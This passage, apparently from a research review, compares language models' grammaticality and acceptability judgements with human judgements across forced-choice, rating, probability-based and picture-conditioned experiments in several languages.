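Qiu and colleagues list five sentence pairs for which more than 90% of people chose the sentence linguists accept, while ChatGPT chose the other one in more than 90% of its runs. About 13 people judged each pair, so at most one person per pair disagreed with the linguists.

| ChatGPT's choice | People's choice |
|---|---|
| Who asked who the hell out? | Who the hell asked who out? |
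| A cuter surfer than my husband came along the beach. | A surfer cuter than my husband came along the beach. |
| The teacher spoke together after class. | The teacher and principal spoke together after class. |
| There has been considered a man sick. | There has been a man considered sick. |
| They knew and we saw Mark would skip work. | They knew and we saw that Mark would skip work. |

Some of these mistakes are easier to understand than others. "A cuter surfer" has the adjective in its usual place before the noun, and "that" is normally optional after "saw", though linguists hold that it can't be dropped when two verbs share the clause that follows. The sentences about the sick man are both awkward. The mistake about the teacher is harder to excuse, because "together" requires more than one person and any speaker who thinks briefly about the meaning will notice that somebody is missing.

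Qiu and colleagues looked for a feature common to the pairs and found none. One possible explanation comes from *Explain-then-Process* (2025), which asked several later models to reason aloud about minimal pairs. The models typically began by paraphrasing the sentences, and the paraphrases often lost the grammatical difference. "The teacher talked after class" would be a natural paraphrase of ChatGPT's choice, and it is grammatical. But ChatGPT answered only "sentence 1" or "sentence 2", so this is a guess.

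These pairs help explain why ChatGPT could agree fairly well with people in the rating tasks but much less in forced choice. A correlation between ratings depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between the pair about Mark, where both versions sound fairly natural, and the pair with "the hell", where both sound odd. The following invented ratings show that two groups can agree on these large differences and still disagree about which version in each pair is better.

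| Sentence | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| They knew and we saw that Mark would skip work | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| They knew and we saw Mark would skip work | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Who the hell asked who out? | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Who asked who the hell out? | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The two columns correlate at 0.87, yet in forced choice the groups would make opposite choices on both pairs.

The correlation is also low because scores varied little from pair to pair. In forced choice, each pair's score is the percentage of grammatical choices, and on most pairs this was close to 100% for both groups. With so little variation, a few dozen pairs like the ones above can lower the correlation, so a value of 0.39 here does not mean that ChatGPT and people usually disagreed.

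### ChatGPT and Vicuna on damaged sentences

Many of the sentences in the 2013 survey are unlike anything a person would write. *Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) used more ordinary material. Its sentences came from Jey Han Lau and colleagues, who had taken text from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and machine-translated it into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. For example, "This essential motion cannot take place except in a liquid medium" came back from Japanese as "This exercise is essential cannot take place except for the liquid medium". They had also collected human ratings of the results.

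The comparison used Vicuna, an openly available chat model with 13 billion parameters, and a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Each model judged 2,469 sentences as natural or unnatural and then rated them on a four-point scale. In the last experiment, the models scored 248 of the sentences from 1 to 100. They again judged every item in 50 separate sessions.

| Task | Correlation of ChatGPT with people | Correlation of Vicuna with people |
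|---|---|---|
| Natural or unnatural | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Four-point scale | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Scale from 1 to 100 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Vicuna did poorly on the four-point scale because it called almost everything "somewhat natural", including the sentences most damaged by Chinese and Japanese translation. People rated the originals at about 3.4 out of 4 and the sentences from Japanese at about 2.0, and ChatGPT's ratings fell similarly. Vicuna improved when it had a hundred numbers to choose from. Qiu and colleagues attribute the greater variation in that experiment to the smaller number of sentences, but a smaller sample should make a correlation less certain, not higher. It seems more likely that Vicuna could tell the sentences apart but four options were too few to show it.

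The response format affected ChatGPT too. When it had to choose between "natural" and "unnatural", it was more extreme than people, accepting the original English more often and rejecting the damaged sentences more often. On the 100-point scale it was more cautious, scoring the originals at about 77, where people gave them 87. ChatGPT therefore can't be called strict or lenient in general.

ChatGPT's correlations here are higher than the 0.69 and 0.72 for sentences from syntax articles. Machine translation produces very large differences in quality, which are easy to agree about, so the higher correlations are not evidence that the model improved between February and June. Machine translation damages meaning as well as grammar. "The necessary motion in addition to the liquid medium does not occur", from the Chinese version, breaks no obvious rule of English but is a strange thing to write.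 A model can do well on this material by recognising fluent, sensible prose, so the results are better evidence about acceptability than about grammaticality.

### The 148 phenomena with newer models

*Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Liu and Reiter, 2026) repeated the forced-choice experiment with all 1,184 pairs, the same prompt and 50 runs per pair. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and openly available GPT-OSS, along with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody appears to have repeated the two rating tasks on all 148 phenomena with newer models, so it is unknown whether the low mixed-effects figures of 73% and 75% would improve.

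Liu and Reiter reported accuracy rather than convergence rates. They measured how often people and models chose the sentence in each pair that linguists accept, and grouped the results by type of phenomenon, such as subject–verb agreement, ellipsis and binding (the rules for what a word such as "himself" can refer to). People's accuracy was around 93% for a typical type, and most of the models did better. The newer models clearly matched linguists' judgements more closely than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS and Claude were close to 100% on most individual pairs, while GPT-3.5's accuracy on individual pairs varied over the whole range.

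Greater accuracy has not necessarily brought models closer to ordinary speakers. Liu and Reiter measured the difference between a model's accuracies and people's with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which one set of figures must shift to match the other. Claude had among the highest accuracies but was furthest from people, at 0.042. GPT-3.5 was at 0.023, and Llama was closest, at 0.019. A model that is nearly always right can't reproduce the errors and disagreements found in a human sample.

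This distance has a serious limitation because it ignores which figure belongs to which type. A model could get a perfect score of zero while doing poorly on agreement and well on ellipsis, the reverse of the human pattern. Correlations across types do take this into account, and Llama's were again the highest, between 0.88 and 0.92. The correlations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are less trustworthy because they are identical under all three prompts that Liu and Reiter tried, which looks like a copying error.

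Ellipsis was hardest for people, at about 80%, while binding was hardest for every model. Claude and GPT-4o did better than people on island effects (restrictions on where a question word can come from), which were very difficult for older models. Replacing "linguist" with "participant" in a shortened prompt changed the results only slightly and in no consistent direction. This makes it less likely that the role in the original prompt distorted the comparison with lay participants, at least in forced choice.

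### Where experts and lay participants part ways

The linguistics blog Language Log reproduced parts of the article on the February 2023 model when it appeared. Its post *Grammatical intuition of ChatGPT* objected that linguists and laypeople mostly make the same judgements, and that the purpose of treating them separately was unclear. A reader found it odd that the article did not cite *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* by Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024). That paper disputes the poor results that Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) reported in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*.

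The objection has some force for the 148 phenomena, where the two groups agree on nine out of ten. An overall rate of 89% can't show which group ChatGPT agrees with on the others. But the distinction matters a lot for some sentences. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, asked 120 lay participants to rate seven such sentences from 1 to 7, some with multiple centre-embedding and others with errors that people tend to miss. If ratings above 3.5 count as "grammatical", lay participants contradicted the theorists' verdict on six of the seven.

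No model could match both groups on these seven sentences, and GPT-4o's answers depended on the role it was given in the prompt. With a neutral prompt, its ratings correlated at 0.60 with lay participants' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.89 when it was told to answer as a linguist who studies language through its use. When told to answer as an expert in generative syntax, the tradition that Chomsky founded, it agreed with the theorists on five of the seven sentences, as did the newer GPT-5.1. Seven sentences is a very small sample, and the correlation of 0.60 is not statistically significant. Still, the differences between prompts make it hard to treat any one set of answers as GPT-4o's own judgement of these sentences.

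Tang and Qu (2026) studied the same problem on a larger scale in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. They took 348 pairs from BLiMP, a widely used English test made of minimal pairs. About 20 people had judged each pair by forced choice. On 19 pairs, at most half of the judges chose the sentence that the test's creators had labelled acceptable. One of these pairs was "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", which split the judges evenly.

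In forced choice, the models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs. A single person agreed with the majority of the others on 87%, and a panel of five on 93%. But people did not support 5.5% of the experts' labels, so a program that always picked the sentence the experts preferred would also agree with the majority on about 94% or 95% of pairs. A model that had learned the experts' answers would therefore probably show high agreement, whether or not it could predict how ordinary speakers react. Where people did not support the label, the models departed from it on only 9% to 20% of pairs, compared with 47% for a single person.

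When the models instead rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, they detected more of the unsupported labels (38% to 52%) but also produced many false alarms. This was partly because Tang and Qu counted ties as disagreements, and ties are common on a five-point scale. All these percentages are rough because there were only 19 unsupported labels in English. People are still hard to replace in studies of where they disagree with experts.

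### Following the pattern of human ratings

Agreement on isolated pairs is a fairly weak test. A more demanding one is whether a model's ratings rise and fall for the same reasons as people's. Cuneo, Graves and colleagues (2025), in *For GPT-4 as with Humans*, tested this with questions such as "Who did the custodian unlock the door while admitting?" People find this worse than the version with "by admitting", although the structure is the same. One theory is that a question draws attention to the person it asks about, and this conflicts with the "while" clause, which treats its content as background.

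Researchers measure how far part of a sentence is background by negating the sentence and checking whether that part still holds. If "She didn't learn about the Civil War while reading the news" is true, she probably did read the news. If "while reading" becomes "by reading", she probably didn't. Cuneo and colleagues gave GPT-4 this test on 144 sentences and separately had it rate related questions and other constructions on a 7-point scale, using items that people had already judged. The more a phrase survived negation, the lower GPT-4 rated the constructions that moved it to the front, and this effect was stronger than in the plain sentences. People had shown the same pattern. GPT-4 showed it again with newly written sentences, so memorization of the published ones can't be the only explanation.

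In another experiment, emphasising the relevant word in an earlier line of dialogue, as in "Marcus didn't write HER a letter", raised GPT-4's rating of the following question by 0.44 points on average. This result is less convincing because the analysis covered only questions that had scored below 6 without emphasis, and items selected for low scores tend to score higher when measured again. The prompt also told GPT-4 to focus on the word in capitals. The main result does not depend on this experiment, and it shows much more than an ability to tell good sentences from bad.

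### Other languages

All of this evidence concerns English, which dominates the text that models learn from. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (Johnsen, 2025) compared English with Norwegian by having GPT-4 and Llama 3 rate 80 sets of sentences from 1 to 5. It checked their ratings against the judgements expected from syntactic theory and collected no new human ratings. Some of the sentences contained parasitic gaps, as in "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?", where "which organization" is understood as the object of both "to" and "in". GPT-4 gave the expected judgement on all the English parasitic gaps.

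GPT-4 did worse on questions that extract the same phrase from two joined clauses. An example is "Which book did John read and Mary review?", which becomes ungrammatical if "it" is added after "read". GPT-4 matched the expected ratings on 83% of the English items but only 29% of the Norwegian ones, where it was off by two points on average. Llama 3 also did poorly on the Norwegian items.

There are reasons to be cautious about this large drop. Johnsen says that some of the Norwegian parasitic-gap sentences had strange meanings, and without ratings from Norwegian speakers, we can't tell how they would have judged the items GPT-4 got wrong. The English answer key also wrongly lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, though Johnsen later treats such sentences as well formed.

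Tang and Qu had human judgements for their other two languages, Quebec French and Dutch. In French, 12 native speakers had judged each of 1,693 pairs, and the three models agreed with the majority on 90% to 91% of pairs in forced choice, slightly less than in English. The models detected 38% to 46% of the unsupported labels, compared with 50% for a single speaker. In Dutch they detected 15% to 43%, compared with 49% for one rater. In all three languages, the models missed labels that native speakers reject, though the shortfall was smaller in French.

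Some of the French cases involve variation that a native speaker would know. The judges were evenly divided between a singular and a plural verb after "la majorité des amis de Pierre" ("most of Pierre's friends"), and none of the models reproduced this split by either method. In another pair, 92% of the judges preferred the French word "copinages" to the English borrowing "plugs", but the models mostly did not show this preference.

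The models show a similar weakness in German. *Almost native (?)* (Catasso, 2026) compared five chat models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 200 native speakers on 150 sentences presented in context. The models agreed well with people on sentences that were plainly right or wrong. They did much worse on regional and social varieties of German, where they tended to apply standard German rules and to give all-or-nothing ratings to sentences that people rated in between. Catasso's summary includes no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear. The "plugs" example also suggests that models' errors don't always favour the standard language.

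## How much do the answers depend on how the model is asked?

Two groups of researchers tested the February 2023 version of ChatGPT on English grammar and got very different results. Qiu and colleagues showed it two sentences at a time and asked which was more acceptable. It picked the grammatical one 88% of the time. Dentella, Günther and Leivada, in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, showed it one sentence at a time and asked whether it was grammatically correct. It was right 57% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The two groups also used different sentences.

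### Asking a model and measuring it

Researchers can test a model's grammar without asking it a question, by measuring the probabilities it assigns to words. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". One method is to feed these words to the model and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Another is to quote the words in a prompt, ask "What word is most likely to come next?", and compare the same two probabilities after the question. Both methods would give the same result if the model's answers perfectly reflected its next-word predictions, but this isn't guaranteed.

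Hu and Levy call the first method direct measurement and the second metalinguistic prompting. They compared the two in three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. For grammar, they used 735 minimal pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In direct measurement, they checked which sentence had the higher probability. In the simplest prompt, they asked which was the better English sentence, listed the two and requested the answer 1 or 2. A second prompt begins with "You are a helpful writing assistant" and has an instruction instead of the question. In a third, the sentences come before the question. In a separate experiment, they gave the models one sentence at a time and asked whether it was a good sentence of English, yes or no.

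Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results, and the few exceptions Hu and Levy list came from word-prediction tasks, not grammar tasks. Every model that did better than chance did better with sentence pairs than with single sentences. The less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less the answers correlated with the direct measurements.

The single-sentence experiment exaggerates the advantage of direct measurement. The direct method always compares two sentences, so it only has to rank them correctly, while a model answering yes or no has to accept the good sentence and reject the bad one, judging each separately. The experiment with pairs is fairer because both methods compare sentences, and direct measurement still did better.

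Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities correspond to its competence and its answers to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that this distinction does not apply to language models. He reasoned that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but extra time does not help a model, so its mistakes reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that a few examples in the prompt, or a chance to reason first, often do correct a model's mistakes. Their practical conclusion, which is modest and seems right, is that a poor result from a prompt does not prove that the model lacks the piece of grammar being tested.

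The ranking of methods may not hold for every model. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods in English and Chinese, and two of them beat the plain comparison of sentence probabilities. One measures the sentence's probability within a template. The other asks a yes–no question and measures the probabilities of the two answers. The two methods did well on different phenomena, so neither is sufficient on its own. Even when a model's answers are accurate, they may not be reports of its own probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used minimal pairs to test whether models introspect in this way and concluded that they do not.

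### The dispute over eighty sentences

Dentella and colleagues chose eight phenomena, including centre-embedding, the order of adjectives and pronouns, and used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They put every sentence ten times to ChatGPT and to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which gave 800 answers per model. They published the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. Since half of the sentences were grammatical, these two figures determine how often each model accepted each kind of sentence. If $a$ is the accuracy and $y$ the share of "yes" answers, then

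$$\text{yes to grammatical} = y + (a - 0.5), \qquad \text{yes to ungrammatical} = y - (a - 0.5)$$

For ChatGPT this gives 0.75 + 0.07 = 0.82 and 0.75 − 0.07 = 0.68. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Correct | Answered yes | Yes to grammatical | Yes to ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59 | 60 | 69 | 51 |
| text-davinci-003 | 56 | 89 | 95 | 84 |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 75 | 82 | 68 |

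The three models answered yes at very different rates, but each accepted grammatical sentences only slightly more often than ungrammatical ones. The 80 people who judged the same sentences did far better than the models on the ungrammatical sentences, but no better on the grammatical ones.

The bias towards "yes" helps to explain why ChatGPT looked so much better in the experiments on the 148 phenomena. Qiu and colleagues also had it rate single sentences, but they checked only whether the grammatical ones scored higher than the ungrammatical ones. Rating every sentence too highly doesn't lower a model's score on that test, but on a yes–no test it makes the model get most of the ungrammatical sentences wrong.

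In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald, Lupyan, Ivanova and Levy re-tested the models in two ways. First, they paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the feature being tested, and compared the probabilities that the two davinci models assigned to the sentences in each pair. The models were right on all or nearly all of the pairs, except those testing centre-embedding, on which people had also done slightly worse than chance (47.1%). The less surprising (more probable) a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people called it grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 between surprise and acceptance.

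Second, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the human participants. Dentella and colleagues had asked the models an open question and coded the replies, whereas people had to press C for correct or N for not correct. When told to answer C or N, text-davinci-003 lost its bias towards "yes" but text-davinci-002 did not, and both still did little better than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people. The way the researchers had asked therefore caused at least part of the bias in text-davinci-003, but it does not explain why that model could not tell the sentences apart when asked.

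*Reply to Hu et al* (2024), the original team's response, argues that their critics applied different standards to humans and models. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models got credit for ranking two. The reply also argues that if probability reveals grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the models had achieved by answering questions. The team has also objected that the 80 sentences were online by the time GPT-4 took the test, and that the re-test counted some odd replies as correct, such as a continuation that happened to end in the letter C.

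Neither side disputes that the davinci models answered badly, that they ranked pairs well, or that no cut-off on their probabilities works. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) even predicts that cut-offs will fail, because a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to express its meaning.

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. One is whether GPT-4 did well because it had seen the sentences before, which researchers could check with new ones. Another is why some people's judgements differed from the answer key. Dentella and colleagues mention distraction, fatigue and variation between speakers, while Hu, Mahowald and colleagues put much more weight on variation. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", and some accepted every sentence with "themselves"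 referring to one person, which is ordinary usage for many speakers. Variation between speakers seems the better explanation, because people mostly gave the same verdict each time they saw a sentence, and distracted people would be less consistent.

The other disagreements are about what counts as a fair test. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It could have as much grammatical competence as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring such obstacles, which can make a model fail despite having the relevant competence. An argument on the other side is that people can reject a bad sentence without comparing it with another. In the 2013 survey, a single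 cut-off on people's ratings gave the same classification as linguists for about 90% of the sentences.

The fair test depends on what the researcher wants to know. Sentence pairs are a reasonable way to find out whether a model has learned a rule. But a model that stands in for a participant or checks a learner's essay needs to judge sentences individually, and the davinci models could not do that.

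### Unstable answers and temperature

Dentella and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers about the same sentence. They counted oscillations, where an answer differs from the previous one about that sentence, and deviations, where it differs from the model's more frequent answer. Five yeses followed by five noes contain one oscillation, and ten strictly alternating answers contain nine, but both sequences contain five deviations. The models changed their answer on about one repetition in five and averaged 1.84 deviations per sentence.

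The least stable answers were text-davinci-002's on ungrammatical sentences, with an estimated 2.8 to 3.8 deviations out of a possible five. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the model still tended to prefer one answer, because the figure is below five. But random answers would also average below five. Exact five–five splits are fairly uncommon, so a fair coin tossed ten times shows its rarer side only 3.8 times on average. This makes the evidence that the model preferred either answer much weaker than it looks.

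Instability is also partly a matter of settings. A model computes a probability for each possible answer and then draws one at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, an answer with probability $p_i$ is drawn with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1. Two successive answers then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.94 and successive answers differ only 11% of the time. Near zero, they almost never differ. The same model can therefore look erratic in one experiment and consistent in another just because the temperatures differ.

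Lowering the temperature would not have made the three models more accurate, because it makes whichever answer is already more likely even more likely. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's preferred answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose from 75% to 85%. Temperature seems to matter less in later experiments. In *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) found the same patterns at all the temperatures they tried, from 0.5 to 1.0.

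People's answers in the 2023 experiment may have been stable partly because they remembered what they had answered before. They saw ten sentences ten times each, typically in about nine minutes. Their answers did become steadier with repetition, while the models' did not.

Some later models give much steadier answers. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) had Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models rate "if" sentences five times each. It reports the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items rather than between runs. For acceptability ratings with a plain prompt, the correlation was 0.75 for the smaller Llama model and 0.98 for the larger Qwen model. It fell slightly when the two larger models reasoned before answering.

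### Runs and participants

Repeated runs add little evidence about a construction, as the inflated t-tests on ChatGPT's ratings showed, and they add less the more consistent a model's ratings are. With an intraclass correlation of 0.75, fifty runs per sentence give as much information as about 1.3 independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.98, they give as much as 1.02.

Runs also vary for a different reason than people do. Participants each have their own history with English and their own way of using a rating scale. Runs of one model share all of its parameters and differ only in the random draws. Suppose that half of a group of people accept "themselves" for one person and the other half reject it. A model that says yes with a probability of 0.5 would produce the same total, but its runs would not form two such groups. Given another sentence of this type, the people who accepted the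 first would tend to accept the second, whereas a run that accepted the first would be no more likely than any other to do so.

Qiu and colleagues used statistical models that adjust for individual sentences but not for individual participants or runs, so the models treat 50 runs of ChatGPT and about 13 people per sentence as the same kind of data.

Averaging over runs can make a model's ratings look misleadingly similar to people's. Jang and colleagues averaged ten runs per sentence and found that Qwen2.5-7B's ratings were distributed across the scale more like people's than the other models' ratings were. They caution that this may be only because its ratings varied more from run to run. Repeated runs are a good way to measure how one version of a model responds to one prompt, but varying the prompt, the sentences or the model is a better way to find out whether a result holds more generally.

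### Words, roles, examples and order

Researchers have worded the judgement question in different ways. Dentella and colleagues asked whether sentences were "grammatically correct", Qiu and colleagues asked how "grammatically acceptable" they were, and Jang and colleagues asked how natural they were. "Grammatically correct" may bring to mind the grammar rules taught in school. Dentella and colleagues note that sticklers would reject one of their grammatical sentences for using "who" instead of "whom".

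They also argue that we can learn only about grammaticality from models, because acceptability depends on human concerns such as saving face. Jang and colleagues later found that GPT-4o's ratings of naturalness correlated at 0.89 with people's. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, because the model can evidently predict which sentences people find natural even if it lacks those concerns. None of these experiments changed only the word used to ask for the judgement, so its effect is uncertain.

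Assigning the model a role changes its answers more for some sentences than for others. The effect was small in Liu and Reiter's experiment on the pairs from the 2013 survey, but large for the seven mostly contested sentences that Rakshit and colleagues used. These results are compatible, since a role can only change the answer if people in that role would judge the sentence differently. The instruction to "serve as a linguist" may therefore have affected ChatGPT's answers on contested phenomena, even if it barely changed the overall convergence rate.

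Practice items can come with or without answers. Qiu and colleagues gave ChatGPT six practice sentences for magnitude estimation without the right scores, so it could see how good or bad sentences might be, but not how to score them. Worked examples, which include the answers, can make a bigger difference. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes experiments on agreement in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". One group found that several small models did worse than chance on the inner verb ("holds"). Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that people had received instructions and the models had not. He put two worked examples in the prompt, and a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people. This model was larger than the ones tested earlier, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement, but its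 results improved further with eight examples.

The order of the options may have affected the forced-choice results. Hu and Levy presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. Qiu and colleagues varied the order between pairs, but kept each pair in the same order for all 50 runs. If ChatGPT chose "sentence 1" whenever it was unsure, it would be wrong in nearly every run on difficult pairs with the ungrammatical sentence first, and right in nearly every run on difficult pairs with the grammatical sentence first. ChatGPT may therefore have got some pairs wrong nearly every time because it preferred one position, not because of a gap in its grammar. Running each pair in both orders would distinguish between these explanations.

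Researchers also have to choose whether to give the model one sentence per session or a whole questionnaire. One sentence per session keeps the answers independent, but it makes the model's task less like the human one. People who rate many sentences in a row can settle on a way of using the scale, and the conversion to z-scores relies on each participant having done so. A model given a new session for each sentence has no earlier ratings to stay consistent with.

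### Ratings with pictures

*How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) found that when people read some text before a sentence, they rate bad sentences higher and good ones lower. The paper attributes this to the mental effort of processing the text. Relevant text also raises ratings overall.

Jang and colleagues tested whether pictures have a similar effect on people and models. They took 75 sentences from news, books and Wikipedia and made three damaged versions of each by machine-translating it into Czech, French or German and back. A sentence about hanging felt from a ceiling, for example, came back with the words "believe that the upper ceiling as a canopy". GPT-5 generated a picture for each original sentence. Native speakers rated the sentences from 1 to 4 for naturalness, with the matching picture, an unrelated picture or no picture. Before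 rating, those who saw a picture had to identify its most prominent object.

Seven models did the same task. The table shows people's average ratings and how closely five of the models' ratings correlated with them.

| | No picture | Relevant picture | Irrelevant picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average for original sentences | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.53 |
| People's average for damaged sentences | 1.96 | 2.02 | 1.94 |
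| GPT-4o, correlation with people | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| InternVL3-8B, correlation with people | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correlation with people | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3-1B, correlation with people | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, correlation with people | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Pictures made almost no difference to people's ratings, except that people rated damaged sentences slightly higher when the picture was relevant. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings also hardly changed, while InternVL3-1B's fell sharply. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B used a narrower range of ratings after a picture, much as people do after reading text. Lappin, who worked on the experiment, suggests that people can set a picture aside when they judge a sentence, whereas a model's calculation includes everything that came before. This does not explain why InternVL3-8B's ratings spread further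 apart after a picture.

The picture may not be the whole cause, because the models' input in the picture conditions also included the text of a question about the picture and their own answer to it. A condition with a similar question but no picture would help to separate the effect of the picture from that of the added text.

Jang and colleagues also measured the average log probability per token in the open models, and these figures were much steadier. LLaVA's log probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.74, 0.76 and 0.73 in the three conditions, far more strongly than the ratings it gave when asked. LLaVA had no training in following instructions, so it is a clear example of a model whose probabilities contain information missing from its answers.

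Two other experiments found similar disturbances in other kinds of judgement. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) asked 13 models to label phrases as literal or figurative, going by the sentence alone. A picture that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and a misleading picture changed 19.4%. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown. The models seem to have reacted more to the presence of a picture than to its content. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), pictures raised both people's and models' ratings of single words, but people's ratings did not show the same general loss of accuracy.

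### What remains in models of 2025 and 2026

The bias towards "yes" and the near-chance accuracy look like problems of early models. GPT-4 showed neither on the 80 sentences when it had the same instructions as people, and the best models of 2025 choose correctly on nearly all the pairs from the 2013 survey. Sensitivity to the form of the question has lasted longer, and Tang and Qu's 2026 experiment still found a gap between ratings and forced choice. The method matters for implicature too. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) found that neither prompting nor probability was consistently better for scalar implicature in several small open models.

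Researchers now have less access to models' probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities they needed from one of its GPT-3.5 models. In 2026, Jang and colleagues could measure sentence probabilities only in open models and had to rely on prompts for GPT-4o. Without these probabilities, researchers cannot check whether a closed model's wrong answer reflects a gap in its grammar or only difficulty answering the question.

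## Can the probability a model assigns to a sentence stand in for a judgement?

Researchers who measure a model's probabilities instead of asking it for judgements assume that it gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than comparable ungrammatical ones. Chomsky gave a reason to doubt this in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). Neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", makes sense, and presumably neither had ever occurred in English before he made them up. Yet English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. Chomsky wrote that if we ranked sequences of equal length by how closely they approximate English statistically, we would find "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

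His example is no longer a fair test, because linguists have quoted it so often that it appears many times in any large model's training data. But the general point holds. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word. Joining two good sentences with "and" usually gives another good sentence, but its probability is roughly the product of their probabilities, which is much lower than either.

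*Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016), the source of these examples, also shows that no fixed cut-off on probability could define the grammatical sentences. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1. If a sentence needed a probability of at least 0.01 to count as grammatical, there could be at most 100 grammatical sentences, since 101 would add up to more than 1. A lower cut-off allows more sentences, but still a finite number, and English has infinitely many because there is no longest sentence.

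### Correcting for length and word frequency

Lau and colleagues nevertheless thought that probability could predict acceptability after a correction for sentence length and word frequency. Their most reliable correction for whole sentences was a formula called SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio), which other researchers had devised for a different task:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log p_m(s) - \log p_u(s)}{|s|}$$

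Here $p_m(s)$ is the probability the model gives the sentence, $p_u(s)$ is the product of its words' overall frequencies, and $|s|$ is its length. Suppose a model gives "I saw a cat" a probability of 10⁻⁸ and "I saw a yak" 10⁻¹¹, and the products of their word frequencies are 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁴. In base-10 logarithms, the first sentence scores (−8 + 11)/4 = 0.75 and the second scores (−11 + 14)/4 = 0.75, so the rarity of "yak" does not lower its sentence's score.

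They trained several kinds of model on about 100 million words each and compared the scores with people's average ratings. The best model overall was a recurrent neural network, a type later replaced by the transformers behind today's chatbots. Most of the test sentences had been machine-translated into another language and back. Qiu and colleagues later drew sentences from the British National Corpus set to test ChatGPT and Vicuna. The last set has 133 example sentences by the linguist David Adger. The table shows correlations with the average rating, and its final column gives the correlation for one person's rating of each sentence, picked at random.

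| Test sentences | Network, uncorrected | Network, SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Linguist's examples | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

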